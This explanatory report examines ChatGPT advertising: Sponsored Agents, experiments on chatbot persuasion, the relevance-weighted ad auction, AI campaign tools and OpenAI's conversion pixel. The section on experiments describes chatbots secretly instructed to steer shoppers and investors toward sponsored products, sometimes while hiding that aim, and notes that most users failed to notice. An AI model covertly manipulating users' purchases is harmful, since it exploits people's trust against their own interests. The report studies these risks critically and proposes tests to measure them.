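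Events since February support a milder version of Hitzig's prediction. OpenAI has made the label less prominent, and it now lets advertisers target specific customers with lists of email addresses or phone numbers, as AdExchanger reported in September. The guardrails against narrow targeting that OpenAI promised in February may still limit how advertisers use these lists, but advertisers can target ads far more precisely than they could at first. OpenAI has refused to give them prompts or transcripts, though many would presumably like to have them. The changes so far affect how OpenAI presents and targets ads. They don't alter ChatGPT's answers or let advertisers see users' chats.

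OpenAI responds to this kind of worry by saying it has the opposite incentives. In January it argued that building an ad business on these principles from the start would align its interests with those of its users. Samantha Jacobson, its vice-president for monetization partnerships, told an industry audience in October that "consumer trust is the single most important thing" and that OpenAI would protect it even at the expense of revenue. She also said that who a person is matters less for advertising than what they are trying to do at that moment. If that is right, OpenAI has less need to search the archive that worries Hitzig. But weeks earlier, Jacobson's colleague Colleen Coulter had praised customer lists for adding "an entirely new layer of relevance", and those lists work by identifying people.

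In March, OpenAI reported that ads had had no impact on its measures of consumer trust and that users rarely dismissed them, but it did not publish the figures. They covered only about the first six weeks of ordinary ads, long before the first Sponsored Agent. Trust is also an imperfect measure of separation, since users who don't notice an ad's influence have no reason to trust ChatGPT less.

Keeping the chats separate would not fully address Hitzig's concerns. Tangermann, in *Another OpenAI Researcher Just Quit in Disgust*, quotes her as asking for structures that "avoid excluding people from these tools and potentially manipulating them as consumers". Even if OpenAI kept all four of its promises about separation, the shop's agent could use what the woman said about her mother to talk her into a more expensive table. Preventing that would take rules on how the agent may sell, and OpenAI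 has not published any.

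## Experiments on advertising by chatbots

In most experiments by researchers, chatbots could steer people toward the products a seller wanted to sell. Most of the studies used an assistant that seemed neutral and concealed that it was selling, whereas a Sponsored Agent is a labeled chat that the user chooses to open. Some of the findings therefore apply to Sponsored Agents much better than others do.

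### Does conversation sell more than an ordinary ad?

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read ebooks to choose a book from a catalog of about 5,500. Software randomly marked one book in five as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page with sponsored books at the top. Others talked to a chatbot that showed them a few books at a time, and the researchers varied the chatbot's instructions.

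The table gives the share of each group that chose a sponsored book. It also gives an average detection score. A participant's score is the share of the books they named as promoted that were actually promoted, or zero if they noticed no steering.

| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored book shown first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
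| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with "Sponsored" labels and a warning | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Choosing at random would give about 20%. Moving from a search page to a chatbot added 4.4 percentage points, which could easily be chance, and telling the chatbot to persuade added another 34. The five AI models in the study, one of them from OpenAI, were about equally persuasive. Light prompting may also be enough to make models favor sponsors. According to *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), Wu and colleagues found that most of 23 leading models, when gently nudged, recommended a sponsored flight costing about twice as much.

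The persuading chatbots praised nearly every sponsored book, but praise did not predict whether people chose one. People were more likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot raised caveats about the other books or described them briefly and flatly. These are only correlations, because the researchers did not control which tactics the chatbots used. The chatbots rarely made outright false claims.

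Afterwards, participants could keep their book or take $1 instead. Between 30% and 39% of each group kept the book, with no reliable difference between groups. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the persuaded participants genuinely wanted the book they had picked. It also means that persuasion changed which book people chose but not how much they valued having it. That is enough for a publisher competing with other publishers, but the experiment offers much less evidence that persuasion would help a furniture shop win over people who might not buy a table at all.

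Every participant in the study had to pick a book, and the books cost $7.40 on average. No group saw an ordinary ad under a chatbot's answer, so the study compares persuasion with prominent placement rather than with the ads that ChatGPT already shows.

Using a chatbot can make shopping harder. In *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (2026), people looking for live events took longer and found worse results with a chatbot than with ordinary search filters. The blank chat box did not show them what was available, so they had to guess what to ask for. People who had both tools did about as well as those with filters alone. This should matter less to the woman, who is already looking at a particular table and knows what she wants to ask.

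The largest field trial, *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026), covered 14.8 million visitors to 100 business websites between May and September 2026. It tested Javo, an AI sales agent sold by a company whose founder and chief executive is Benjamin Tannenbaum, the paper's author. Visitors randomly offered Javo brought in 10.0% more revenue each than visitors offered no agent, with a margin of error from 5.1% to 14.9%. The calculation includes everyone offered Javo, not just the roughly 8% who wrote to it, which avoids comparing visitors who chose to chat with everyone else. But the paper reports no study registration or independent statistical review, and many of the sites came through Tannenbaum's network of clients and agencies.

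In the same trial, another group of visitors got an agent running on GPT-5.2, OpenAI's general-purpose model, with the same interface and tools. Javo brought in 16.9% more revenue per visitor than this agent. If that figure and Javo's 10% gain over no agent are both right, visitors offered the GPT-5.2 agent spent about 6% less than visitors offered no agent (1.100 ÷ 1.169 ≈ 0.94), though this is a rough calculation from two uncertain averages. Either the GPT-5.2 agent discouraged customers from spending or the trial's figures are hard to reconcile, and both are reasons not to expect a 10% gain from a Sponsored Agent.

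*Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) describes randomized experiments that academic researchers ran at a large online retail platform, which had added generative AI to seven parts of its business. The effect on sales ranged from none detectable to a 16.3% increase, depending on what the AI replaced. Tannenbaum notes that the largest increase came from a chatbot that answered questions before a purchase, a service customers hadn't had before. The woman can already put her questions to ChatGPT, so the shop's agent adds less for her. Even 16.3% is far below the fivefold improvement that Smartly claims for its chat ads.

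### Do people notice the selling?

In the ebook experiment, only 22.3% of the people whose chatbot was persuading them reported any steering. The share fell to 14.6% when the researchers told the chatbot to hide its purpose. Most people who noticed the steering could correctly name a book the chatbot had been promoting, so the difficulty was in noticing it at all.

An earlier experiment found much more awareness. Werner, Soraperra and colleagues (2024), in *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection*, had 528 people in Britain discuss two Haruki Murakami novels with a shopping assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4. The assistant had secret instructions to favor one novel, and about 61% of participants realized that it was trying to influence them. They had only two books to compare and could earn £2 for guessing correctly. Participants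 also read in their instructions that the assistant served a seller who preferred to sell some books over others, which makes it more like a Sponsored Agent than the assistants in most studies.

Werner and colleagues estimate that about 36% of participants would have switched books if the assistant had favored the other one. The steering worked even on participants who noticed it, though there was weak evidence that it worked better on those who didn't. No group talked to a neutral assistant, so the 36% compares steering toward one book with steering toward the other, and it overstates the effect of steering in a single direction. The purchase was also hypothetical.

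*GenAI Advertising* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) examines ads placed within ordinary chatbot answers. The 179 participants used a chatbot for tasks such as planning meals and writing cover letters. For some, the chatbot worked brand names into its replies. For 58 of them, each reply with an ad also had a small "Sponsored" link in the corner. About half of the 58 said they had not noticed the link, and no more than four clicked it. Most people in the groups with ads noticed products or brands, but many took them for suggestions, including one who wrote, "I felt like it was just giving suggestions."

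Some participants asked the chatbot about the ads or told it to stop showing ads. Users of a Sponsored Agent may well do the same. The agent's answer to a question like "who do you work for?" would then be part of the disclosure. OpenAI has not said how the agent will answer.

*Monetizing the Conversation* (Zhuang, Chen and Wan, 2026) found that ads blended into a chatbot's replies left traces of the brand in people's memory, even though few could consciously recognize it afterwards. Adding ads did not reduce satisfaction or trust across the paper's two online experiments. OpenAI likewise reported in March that ads had not hurt its own measures of trust.

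### Does a label weaken the effect?

With labels and a warning, 55.5% of people chose a sponsored ebook, compared with 61.2% without them. Salvi and colleagues could not rule out chance, but their margins of error allow for anything from a drop of about 12 points to a rise of about 1. The comparison is also a little less secure because the labeled group was recruited separately and took part two weeks later. Even with a 12-point drop, people would have chosen sponsored books much more often with the labeled chatbot than with the one that merely showed sponsored books first.

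The detection score was only 35.1% in the group that saw the word "Sponsored". The survey asked whether the system had been biased, and the researchers suspect that participants saw the label without concluding that the chatbot's reasoning was slanted. A reader can learn from a label on a book who paid, but not that the lukewarm description of the next book is part of the sales pitch.

The best evidence on chatbots that openly have a stake in the user's choice comes from finance. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) asked people to choose between two funds that tracked the same imaginary stock index but charged different fees. The first fund took 2 units from each payment and 9% of the total at the end, while the second took 6 units and 3%. Before any change in the index, an investor paying in 100 units at a time would keep 98 × 0.91 = 89.2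 units of each payment in the first fund and 94 × 0.97 = 91.2 in the second, so the second was better. For someone paying in 45 units at a time, the first was better. Each investor therefore had one right answer, regardless of how the index performed or how much risk they were willing to take.

Some investors got no advice, and 63.7% of them chose the better fund. The rest got advice from a chatbot or a person, each with a reason to promote one randomly chosen fund. Some were told that the chatbot came from their bank, and that another participant, representing the bank, would earn a bonus depending on their choice. The table shows how many chose the better fund.

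| Adviser | When promoting the better fund | When promoting the worse fund |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot presented as neutral | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Bank's chatbot, financial interest disclosed | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Ordinary person on commission | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| Professional financial adviser on commission | 82.2% | 38.4% |

Disclosing the bank's interest made no detectable difference, though Greubel and colleagues had predicted it would make investors more skeptical. The bank's chatbot was clearly more persuasive than an ordinary person on commission. The group with professional advisers had only 200 investors, so its comparison with the chatbots is less certain. Competence offered investors little protection. Among those who paid in the larger amounts, 87.7% chose correctly on their own, but only 47.9% did when the bank's chatbot promoted the wrong fund.

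Two features of the design probably weakened the disclosure's effect. Investors knew that the bank had a favorite but not which fund it was, so they couldn't tell which way to correct for the bias. They also had little reason to try, because at average returns, someone investing 100 units at a time would have lost about 6 pence by choosing the wrong fund.

Labels may affect trust more than choices. Tang and colleagues found that people trusted the chatbot less when it carried the "Sponsored" link. *How Sponsored Content Affects Consumer Decisions in AI-Powered Retail*, from the Nuremberg Institute for Market Decisions, describes an experiment in which 555 people imagined buying a tablet with the help of an AI sales assistant. A "sponsored" label had no direct effect on whether they followed the assistant's recommendation, but it made the assistant seem less honest, and people who thought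 it less honest were less likely to follow it. The label no longer hurt the assistant's reputation when a talking avatar replaced a simple touchscreen. If that result holds elsewhere, more engaging agents would need stronger labels.

One much larger effect of disclosure is probably irrelevant here. Tannenbaum cites a 2019 experiment by Luo and colleagues on loan renewals, in which telling customers early that they were dealing with a bot cut purchases by more than 79.7%. Those customers might otherwise have thought the bot was human. ChatGPT users already know they are talking to a machine, but they need to know whom it works for.

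For *LLMAdBench*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 18,576 human judgments on where an ad should go in a chatbot's answer. Labeling the ad shifted people's preferred position toward the end of the answer, close to where OpenAI puts its ads. The study did not record what people clicked or bought.

### What carries over to Sponsored Agents

Of these findings, the low detection rates apply least well to Sponsored Agents. The woman opens the shop's agent from an ad, so she already knows it is advertising, which most participants in these experiments had to work out. She may still forget this partway through a long conversation, or remember it but not think about what it implies. Only the second risk has much evidence behind it.

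The 61.2% figure doesn't transfer either. Participants had to choose a book, and the chatbot could criticize competing books in the same list. An agent for a single furniture maker has no competitors' products on its list. But Wayfair sells many brands, so its agent could praise an expensive table and show little enthusiasm for a cheap one, much as the chatbots in the ebook study did with books.

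The finding that applies best to the woman's case is that a chatbot can steer people even when its interest is disclosed. But she knows more than the investors did. She knows the shop wants to sell her a table, so she can discount a suggestion to buy one today. She probably doesn't know which table earns the shop the most, which puts her in much the same position as an investor who knew the bank had a favorite fund but not which one. Disclosure may therefore protect her better against buying a table she doesn't need than against choosing the wrong one. She also has hundreds of dollars at stake instead of pennies, and can leave the chat to check a claim elsewhere.

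Such an agent could also be useful. In the financial study, the chatbot raised the share of good choices from 63.7% to 90.0% when the bank's and the investor's interests coincided. If the shop profits most from selling her a table that fits and that she'll keep, its agent may serve her well. If OpenAI limits the agent to answering questions from the product feed, the ebook results suggest that it would sway her very little. The agent's effect on her therefore depends largely on OpenAI's limits on what businesses may tell their agents to do, which it has not published.

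### A test of the real format

OpenAI and a large retailer could settle much of this with one experiment. They would run an ordinary ad with a neutral button such as "Find out more" and randomly send each person who clicked it to the retailer's website, an agent that only answers questions, or an agent instructed to sell. They would count purchases by everyone who clicked, including those who closed the chat immediately.

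If 5% of the people sent to the website bought something, the experiment would need about 31,000 clicks in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 5.5%. At $3 to $5 a click, OpenAI's suggested starting bid for ordinary ads, the three groups would cost roughly $280,000 to $470,000 in total. With a neutral button, the experiment would not measure whether the words "Chat with us" attract or repel people. Measuring that would require varying the button and counting everyone who saw the ad. If 1% of viewers clicked and 5% of those bought something, each group would need about 3.3 million people, which is feasible for a service of ChatGPT's size.

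The same experiment could test the label by keeping it fixed at the top of the screen in half of the chats and letting it scroll away in the rest. People would then say in a short survey who the agent had been working for.

Sales alone would not show whether the agent had helped customers, so the researchers should also compare the prices people paid and how many items they returned. Tannenbaum reports a return rate of 4.0% with Javo and 4.1% without it, which is reassuring if independent review confirms it. If the selling agent moved people to more expensive tables and they returned more of those tables, it would have been persuading customers against their own interests. A retailer already has the sales and return records, but only OpenAI can vary how the agent behaves and how it labels the chat.

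## How ads are chosen and priced, and the AI tools for running campaigns

When the woman asks ChatGPT how to furnish a small dining room, several businesses may want their ads shown under the answer. OpenAI's advertising system identifies which ads suit the conversation and holds an auction among them. OpenAI also gives advertisers AI tools that write ads, set up campaigns and suggest changes, so businesses that use these tools get advice on their ad spending from the company they are paying.

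### Matching an ad to a conversation

OpenAI says its system considers the subject of the current conversation and what the user is trying to do. The system also considers the ad's title, description and landing page, and the advertiser's context hints, which describe the conversations where the ad might be useful.

Advertisers attach hints to an ad group, a set of ads for one product, service or customer need. A plumber, for instance, might keep emergency repairs and preventive maintenance in separate groups. OpenAI's *Create Ad Groups for ChatGPT Ads* gives "cushioned everyday running shoes for beginners training for their first 5K" as a better hint than "running shoes".

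Hints are looser than search advertising keywords. On Google, an advertiser can ask for its ad to appear only for searches that mean the same as a chosen phrase. OpenAI treats a hint as information about relevance and doesn't guarantee that the ad will appear in any particular conversation. The furniture maker's ad might run under a chat about hosting Thanksgiving in a studio apartment, even if nobody mentions a table. It might also not run in a chat that repeats the hint word for word. Since OpenAI doesn't report the prompts behind ads, the furniture maker can test a hint only by changing it and seeing how the totals change.

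Advertisers have firmer control over who can see an ad. According to OpenAI's *Creating campaigns for ChatGPT Ads*, they can choose countries and, for most campaigns, smaller areas such as cities or postal codes. They can also choose between phones and computers, and include or exclude people on a customer list. They need at least 25,000 matched users to target a list, but since about the end of August they have been able to use shorter lists to exclude people. Excluding a short list doesn't concentrate ads on a few identifiable individuals, as targeting one would, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI drops 25,000-user floor for ChatGPT ad exclusion audiences* (2026). The furniture maker could therefore stop paying to reach 3,000 people who had already bought a table.

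OpenAI said in May, in *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads*, that agencies and other partners could help with budgets, bids and ads, but that its own system made every delivery decision. OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026) also rules out ads in conversations that the company considers unsafe for brands or too sensitive for the user.

If the user has turned on ad personalization, the system can use more than the current chat to choose ads. In February, Search Engine Roundtable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads Go Live With User Ad Controls* described a setting that let OpenAI also use past conversations and memories. The setting was unavailable to users who had turned off ChatGPT's memory. Suppose the woman told ChatGPT in March that she was moving to a smaller apartment. With these settings on, the system could use that in October to favor an ad for a folding table. It would have to rely on what she said in October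 if personalization were off.

OpenAI's guide for advertisers mentions "select signals" from the user's wider use of ChatGPT but does not list them. In Europe, OpenAI launched ads without personalization. According to PPC Land, it chose those ads using only the conversation, the user's general location and the type of device.

### The auction

OpenAI calls its auction "relevance-weighted" and "second-price". Relevance weighting means a more relevant ad can beat one with a higher bid. In a second-price auction, the winner pays just enough to stay ahead of the runner-up, which is usually less than it bid.

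OpenAI has not published its formula. The simplest version would multiply each bid by a relevance score. In this example, which uses invented numbers, three advertisers want the place under the woman's question, and each has set the most it will pay for a click.

| Advertiser | Maximum bid per click | Relevance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small table maker | $4.00 | 0.9 | 3.6 |
| Large furniture chain | $6.00 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
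| Kitchenware shop | $5.00 | 0.3 | 1.5 |

The table maker wins even though it bid the least. It could have matched the chain's score with a bid of $3.33 (3.0 ÷ 0.9), so it pays about that much if the woman clicks. If only the bids had counted, the chain would have won and paid $5, the kitchenware shop's bid.

The chain could still take the top place by bidding $8, which would give it a score of 4.0. It would then pay 3.6 ÷ 0.5 = $7.20 a click, more than twice what the table maker pays for the same place. The table maker could lower its own price to $3.00 a click without changing its bid if a better description raised its relevance from 0.9 to 1.0.

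In this kind of auction, a business does best by bidding what a click is worth to it. Suppose a click is worth $4 to the table maker. If it bid $3, its score would be 2.7, and it would lose a click that it could have bought for $3.33. If it bid $5 while the chain bid $8, it would win but pay $4.44 (4.0 ÷ 0.9), more than the click is worth. This reasoning is exact for one auction with one place, but only a rough guide for a business that enters thousands of auctions with a limited budget.

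It also depends on a relevance score that advertisers can't verify. The table maker would still win if OpenAI scored it at 0.8, but its price would rise to $3.75. The owner would see a higher average price in Ads Manager without knowing whether a rival had bid more or OpenAI had changed the score. Nothing suggests that OpenAI manipulates the scores, but regulators have accused Amazon of manipulating ad auctions. The Chinese news site Wallstreetcn reported on 1 September that the US Federal Trade Commission and 22 states had sued Amazon, alleging that it overcharged advertisers by more than $20 billion in five years.

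Some advertisers bid for impressions instead of clicks. To compare the two kinds of bid in one auction, a system has to estimate how often people will click. If 0.5% of people who see the table maker's ad click on it, a $4 bid per click is worth 2 cents per impression, the same as a CPM bid of $20. OpenAI says it selects ads by "expected relevance and outcomes", which suggests it makes estimates like this, but it hasn't explained how it combines them.

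### Paying for views, clicks or likely buyers

An advertiser starts by choosing one of three objectives. With Views, it pays for every thousand impressions. With Clicks, it pays for each valid click. With Conversions, OpenAI's system tries to show the ad to people who are likely to buy or sign up, but the advertiser still pays by the click or by the thousand impressions rather than per conversion.

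Suppose the table maker pays $3.33 a click and 2 in every 100 clicks lead to a sale. Each sale then costs about $167 in advertising. If choosing Conversions raised the rate to 3 sales in 100 clicks, each sale would cost $111, as long as the price of a click stayed the same. That price could rise, because other advertisers also want likely buyers and may bid more for them. The table maker also owes money for clicks when OpenAI wrongly predicts who will buy, so 100 clicks with no sales would still cost $333.

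The minimum daily budget for an account billed in US dollars is $25. OpenAI treats this as a weekly average, so it can spend up to $50 on a single day but no more than $175 from Sunday to Saturday if the budget stays the same. A campaign that uses up its weekly money by Thursday may stop running until Sunday, even though Ads Manager still marks it as active. At $3.33 a click, $175 buys about 52 clicks, enough for roughly one sale.

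Advertisers who want a firmer limit can set a total for the whole campaign. New advertisers may not see the option to choose a start date until after they have published their first campaign, and by then the ads could already be running.

According to PPC Land, OpenAI made automated bidding the default in new ad groups in August, so an advertiser may never choose a bid. This spares beginners from working out what a click is worth, but it means that OpenAI sets both the bid and the relevance score.

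### A small shop runs a campaign

Asad Awan, who was leading monetization at OpenAI, described the company's ambition on a podcast in February. He imagined a business owner typing "my goal is sell these shoes more in Midwest and go", after which the system would run experiments, choose a bid and report back (PPC Land, 2026). He said friends of his had founded a shoe company and handled almost everything themselves, but had to hire three specialists to run their ads.

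The September tools do part of this. Suppose the table maker has three employees, and the owner has never bought an ad. He adds the Ads Manager plugin to ChatGPT, connects the shop's advertising account, pastes in the shop's web address and asks for a campaign for a new extendable table. OpenAI had emailed advertisers about the plugin roughly two weeks before the September announcement, and Search Engine Roundtable's *ChatGPT Ads Manager Plugin, Audience Updates, Product Feeds & More* (2026) reproduces the email. The plugin can turn a website or a written brief into ready-to-launch ads, write variations and work out why an ad isn't running. It also works in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool.

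The owner could also start in Ads Manager. Marketing Brew's *OpenAI looks to streamline ChatGPT ad campaign creation with redesigned onboarding experience* reports that Zoheb Hajiyani, who works on OpenAI's products, said new advertisers could build a campaign in under 60 seconds. The owner enters a web address and clicks "Ad Preview". OpenAI's model then works out what the business sells and to whom, suggests where in ChatGPT its ads might fit, and drafts an ad with text and a picture. The owner will need more than a minute to check the draft.

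Ads Manager can suggest more text and images once the campaign exists. It had been offering ready-made variations since at least July, when Search Engine Roundtable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads Generated Ads For You* (2026) showed a button labeled "Review and create". If the landing page lists the table as extending from 4 feet to 6, the tool might suggest the headline "A Small Table with Room for Guests", which the owner can use, edit or ignore.

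He can also turn on text customization, the September option that adapts existing titles and descriptions to each conversation. Someone talking about a studio apartment might then see "An Extendable Table for Your Studio", and someone who prefers Spanish might see the ad in Spanish.

A week later, he asks the plugin how the campaign is going. It reviews the results and lists recommendations in order of priority. It shows a preview of each recommended change and applies it only after he confirms. OpenAI's help center also mentions "recommendation-only reviews", which would suit an owner who wants advice but prefers to make changes himself.

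The confirmation step makes the plugin more cautious than some rivals. PPC Land notes that Meta let outside AI tools change advertisers' campaigns from its launch in April, while Microsoft's version only let them read data. But confirmation helps only if the person giving it understands the choice, and an owner who doesn't know what a click is worth to him can't judge a suggestion to raise the maximum bid to $5.

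He also has very little data. At 52 clicks a week and a 2% chance of a sale from each, a campaign that is working as expected would produce no sales in about 35% of weeks (0.98 to the power of 52). If he changed the ad after every bad week, he would often be replacing one that worked. OpenAI updates clicks about every 15 minutes, but spending figures can arrive seven or eight hours late, so at lunchtime a campaign may look cheaper than it is.

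OpenAI has since given advertisers more information. In October it began emailing them weekly summaries, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads New Visual Ad Formats, Updated Conversion Page, Performance Emails*. In late November it added estimates of how many different people saw an ad and how often, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *ChatGPT Ads New Call-To-Actions, Business Agents Expand, More Audience Metrics & More*.

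The November update also added Sponsored Agents to Ads Manager. Advertisers with access can now add their business agent to an eligible campaign, and businesses in some countries outside the United States can create the free version.

### Connecting HubSpot and Shopify

The two integrations let a business manage its ads from software it already uses. With HubSpot, it can create ads, track their results and follow up leads (people who have shown an interest in buying), according to the Italian report *OpenAI reinventa la pubblicità con l'IA* (2026). The table maker would get little from this when it sells a single table online, but more when a restaurant manager clicks the ad and fills in a form asking for a quote on 20 tables. HubSpot keeps her request with the shop's other customer records, so the owner can see that he needs to call her back.

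The Shopify app is a better fit for everyday sales. Merchants in the United States could install it from Shopify's app store when OpenAI announced it, and merchants elsewhere could a week later. It uses the products already in Shopify Catalog, so a shop selling 40 tables doesn't have to enter each one again. OpenAI says in *Create Campaigns from Product Feeds* that ads made from product catalogs have been among the best performers so far, but it doesn't say how much of this is due to the format and how much to the retailers that use it.

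HubSpot and Shopify each have another ChatGPT connection that is easily confused with the advertising one. OpenAI's *AI for your marketing team's most ambitious work* describes a HubSpot plugin that brings customer and campaign information into ChatGPT Work, a version of ChatGPT that draws on a business's other software. Shopify has an app that lets ChatGPT use a merchant's store data.

| Connection | What goes to OpenAI | What comes back | What the business approves |
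|---|---|---|---|
| Ads Manager plugin | Instructions, and a website or brief | Draft ads, results and recommendations | Access to view and change its ad account, then each recommended change |
| HubSpot's link to ChatGPT Ads | Ads and campaign settings | Results | A link between its HubSpot and ChatGPT Ads accounts |
| HubSpot plugin for ChatGPT | Customer and campaign information | Analysis and drafts | The plugin's access to HubSpot |
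| ChatGPT Ads app for Shopify | Catalog products and campaign settings | Information for managing the campaigns | Installation of the app |
| Shopify's app in ChatGPT | The store data that the merchant authorizes | Answers and other work in ChatGPT | Three separate confirmations, for one store at a time |

For the two advertising links, the table lists the minimum data that must be transferred for the features to work. For example, the restaurant manager's details can go from the form to HubSpot without passing through OpenAI, although the tools that measure conversions may send some of them there. The owner should read the permission screen before connecting anything, because it may grant more access than he needs.

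Shopify products can also appear in ChatGPT without an ad. OpenAI's *Shopping from Shopify merchants in ChatGPT* says that shops may come up when they are relevant, so a merchant whose product appears there can't be sure that an ad campaign was the reason.

### Advice from the company that sells the ads

Shortly after Awan's podcast, Anthony Higman, who works in online advertising, joked on X that there was "no chance" ChatGPT would tell advertisers to keep default settings meant to drain their budgets. OpenAI earns more when advertisers spend more, and even the helpful assistant Awan described asked, "Do you want to spend more money on this?"

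Accurate advice can still be bad for the shop. Suppose the shop earns $200 on each table before advertising, and $175 a week in ads brings in one sale, for a profit of $25. The plugin suggests doubling the budget. Sales rise to an average of 1.6 a week, so the shop earns $320 on its tables and spends $350 on ads. The plugin could truthfully report that sales had risen by 60%, but the shop would now be losing $30 a week. To give better advice, the plugin would need the shop's earnings per table, so that it could compare the earnings from the extra sales with the extra $175 spent on ads.

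OpenAI has several replies. Awan said the company ranks value to advertisers above its own revenue, but below users' trust and value to users. OpenAI's *Frequently asked questions* says the goal for conversion campaigns is to get better results, "not simply use the full budget". The owner sets the budget, and the plugin asks before applying its recommendations.

OpenAI also has a commercial reason to give good advice, because advertisers who lose money tend to leave. In October, advertising specialist Melissa Mackey said she had paused her test of ChatGPT ads because the leads were poor. But this incentive works best when advertisers can tell they are losing money. A large retailer with analysts would soon notice. A shop with one sale a week needs the advice more but might take months to notice, and OpenAI says it has no benchmarks yet against which the owner could compare results.

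They may have no better adviser, though. PPC Land cites a survey in which 52% of small businesses had less than $1,000 a month for marketing. OpenAI's $25 daily minimum would take $750 of that over 30 days, leaving too little to hire a specialist, so without the plugin a small shop will often have to guess. Many agencies also charge a percentage of what their clients spend, which gives them much the same conflict of interest.

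Higman was right that defaults would matter. Since August, OpenAI has turned on three things by default: automated bidding for new ad groups, a feature that sends OpenAI hashed (scrambled) customer details from advertisers' websites, and automatic changes to ads. These defaults don't prove that OpenAI is draining budgets, and automated bidding could easily help a beginner who would otherwise bid too much.

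A researcher could test the plugin's advice by connecting it to campaigns that were clearly losing money and counting how often it recommended spending less. More simply, an owner can give the same figures, along with his profit on each table, to another company's chatbot and compare the answers. He can also set a spending limit before he starts. OpenAI's *Advertise in ChatGPT* offers new advertisers $500 in credit once they have spent $500. At $3.33 a click, the full $1,000 would buy about 300 clicks, which would lead to around six sales if 2% of clicks became sales. That is still a small sample, but he would learn much more from it than from a single week.

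### Ads the shop has never read

In July, Ads Manager was offering ready-made ads for review, and even Higman said he liked that they were "suggestions at this point". In September, text customization was also off unless advertisers turned it on. On 30 October, OpenAI turned on a broader feature, creative enhancements, for new and existing self-service campaigns. It had emailed advertisers about ten days earlier and respected existing opt-outs.

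Creative enhancements go further than the September option. Search Engine Roundtable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads Enabling Creative Enhancements* (2026) quotes OpenAI saying the system can write new headlines and descriptions, translate them, resize images and send people to a different page of the advertiser's website. It can do this in advance or during the conversation, and the advertiser doesn't have to approve each version. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Ads Turns On Automatic Ad Changes By Default* reports that Ads Manager doesn't preview every version. One setting covers all the changes, so an advertiser who wants resized images apparently has to accept rewritten headlines too.

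OpenAI says the system works from the existing ad and landing page, but it could still distort them. If the shop's page says the table has solid oak legs and an oak veneer top, the system might shorten this to "Solid Oak Table for Small Rooms". That headline would be false, even though each word has some basis in the page. The shop could then face an angry customer over a claim that nobody there wrote or read.

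Digiday's *OpenAI moves to automate ad creative* reported around June that OpenAI's terms require advertisers to review generated ads and make sure they are accurate. OpenAI accepts no responsibility for losses from ads that the advertiser chooses to "approve or use". That was reasonable when the tools produced drafts, but it is much harder to defend when the system writes a headline during someone's conversation, because the advertiser can't review it first. Leaving the default setting on might still count as using the headline.

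The feature has benefits for a small business. The owner can't write a separate ad for every kind of conversation, and he may not speak Spanish. If customized text makes the ad more relevant, it could also lower his costs. In the auction example, raising the relevance score from 0.9 to 1.0 saved the table maker 33 cents a click. But a misleading headline may attract people who want a solid oak table and leave as soon as they read the page, and the shop would still pay for those clicks.

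OpenAI warns that changes in results over time don't prove what the enhancements did. Each campaign can have its own setting, so the owner could run one with the enhancements and one without, but the comparison would be fair only if OpenAI assigned people to the campaigns at random.

Turning the feature off restores the owner's title, description and link. It doesn't seem to remove the short introduction that OpenAI's system generates for every ad, which Search Engine Journal describes as separate from the text that advertisers supply.

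Listing every version that people saw in Ads Manager would be the obvious remedy, but it could weaken conversation privacy. Suppose the woman tells ChatGPT that she is expecting a baby, and the system writes the headline "A Round-Edged Table for Your New Arrival". If the shop could see that headline next to a single click at 9:14 p.m., and its website had a visitor at the same time, it would learn something she had told only ChatGPT. Even without a list, the ad could reveal as much if the system changed its link to take her straight to the shop's page of furniture for families with babies.

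OpenAI could reduce the first risk by listing only the versions that many people have seen, much as it holds back insights from business agents until there are enough conversations. The shop could then catch a false headline that reached thousands of people. It would still miss false headlines written for a single customer, so OpenAI would have to check those itself.

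## How OpenAI measures whether an ad led to a sale

To judge his ads, the table maker's owner needs to know which clicks led to sales, but at first OpenAI couldn't tell him. Advertisers in the February test got counts of impressions and clicks. Some estimated the rest with rough methods and spreadsheets, according to Digiday's *OpenAI starts laying foundations for ChatGPT ads in EU*.

In April, Digiday's *OpenAI builds tool to track whether ChatGPT ads convert* reported that selected advertisers had a pixel, code that sends OpenAI data on what visitors do on the advertiser's website. By about 1 May, OpenAI had added consent controls to the pixel and, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI's privacy policy now lets advertisers send purchase data*, had extended its privacy policy to cover purchase data from advertisers. On 5 May, OpenAI released the pixel more widely, together with the Conversions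 API, which lets a shop's server send the same data.

### One order, reported twice

Suppose the woman clicks the table maker's ad on a Monday, looks around the website and leaves. On Friday she goes back on the same computer and orders a box of wood samples for $25.99, the amount OpenAI uses for the example order in its instructions for developers.

When she clicks the ad, OpenAI adds a click reference called oppref to the end of the landing page's address. This string of letters and numbers means nothing to the shop but lets OpenAI recognize the click. The pixel copies it into a cookie named __oppref on the shop's domain. Her browser sends this cookie only to the shop, but the pixel's code can read it on the shop's site and send the reference to OpenAI.

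According to OpenAI's *Measurement Pixel*, as it stood on 24 November, the cookie lasts 30 days, and the 30 days restart if she arrives through another ad. A second cookie, __obref, holds a random reference for her browser on that shop's website and lasts 365 days. Browser restrictions can shorten both periods.

On Friday, the shop's confirmation page triggers the pixel to report an order. The report gives the amount as 2599, in cents, and the currency as US dollars. The pixel adds the time, the address of the shop's site and the reference from Monday's click.

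The shop's server then reports the same order through the Conversions API. An ad blocker may stop the pixel, but it can't stop a message from the shop's server. The server doesn't pick up oppref automatically, so the shop has to save the reference and pass it on.

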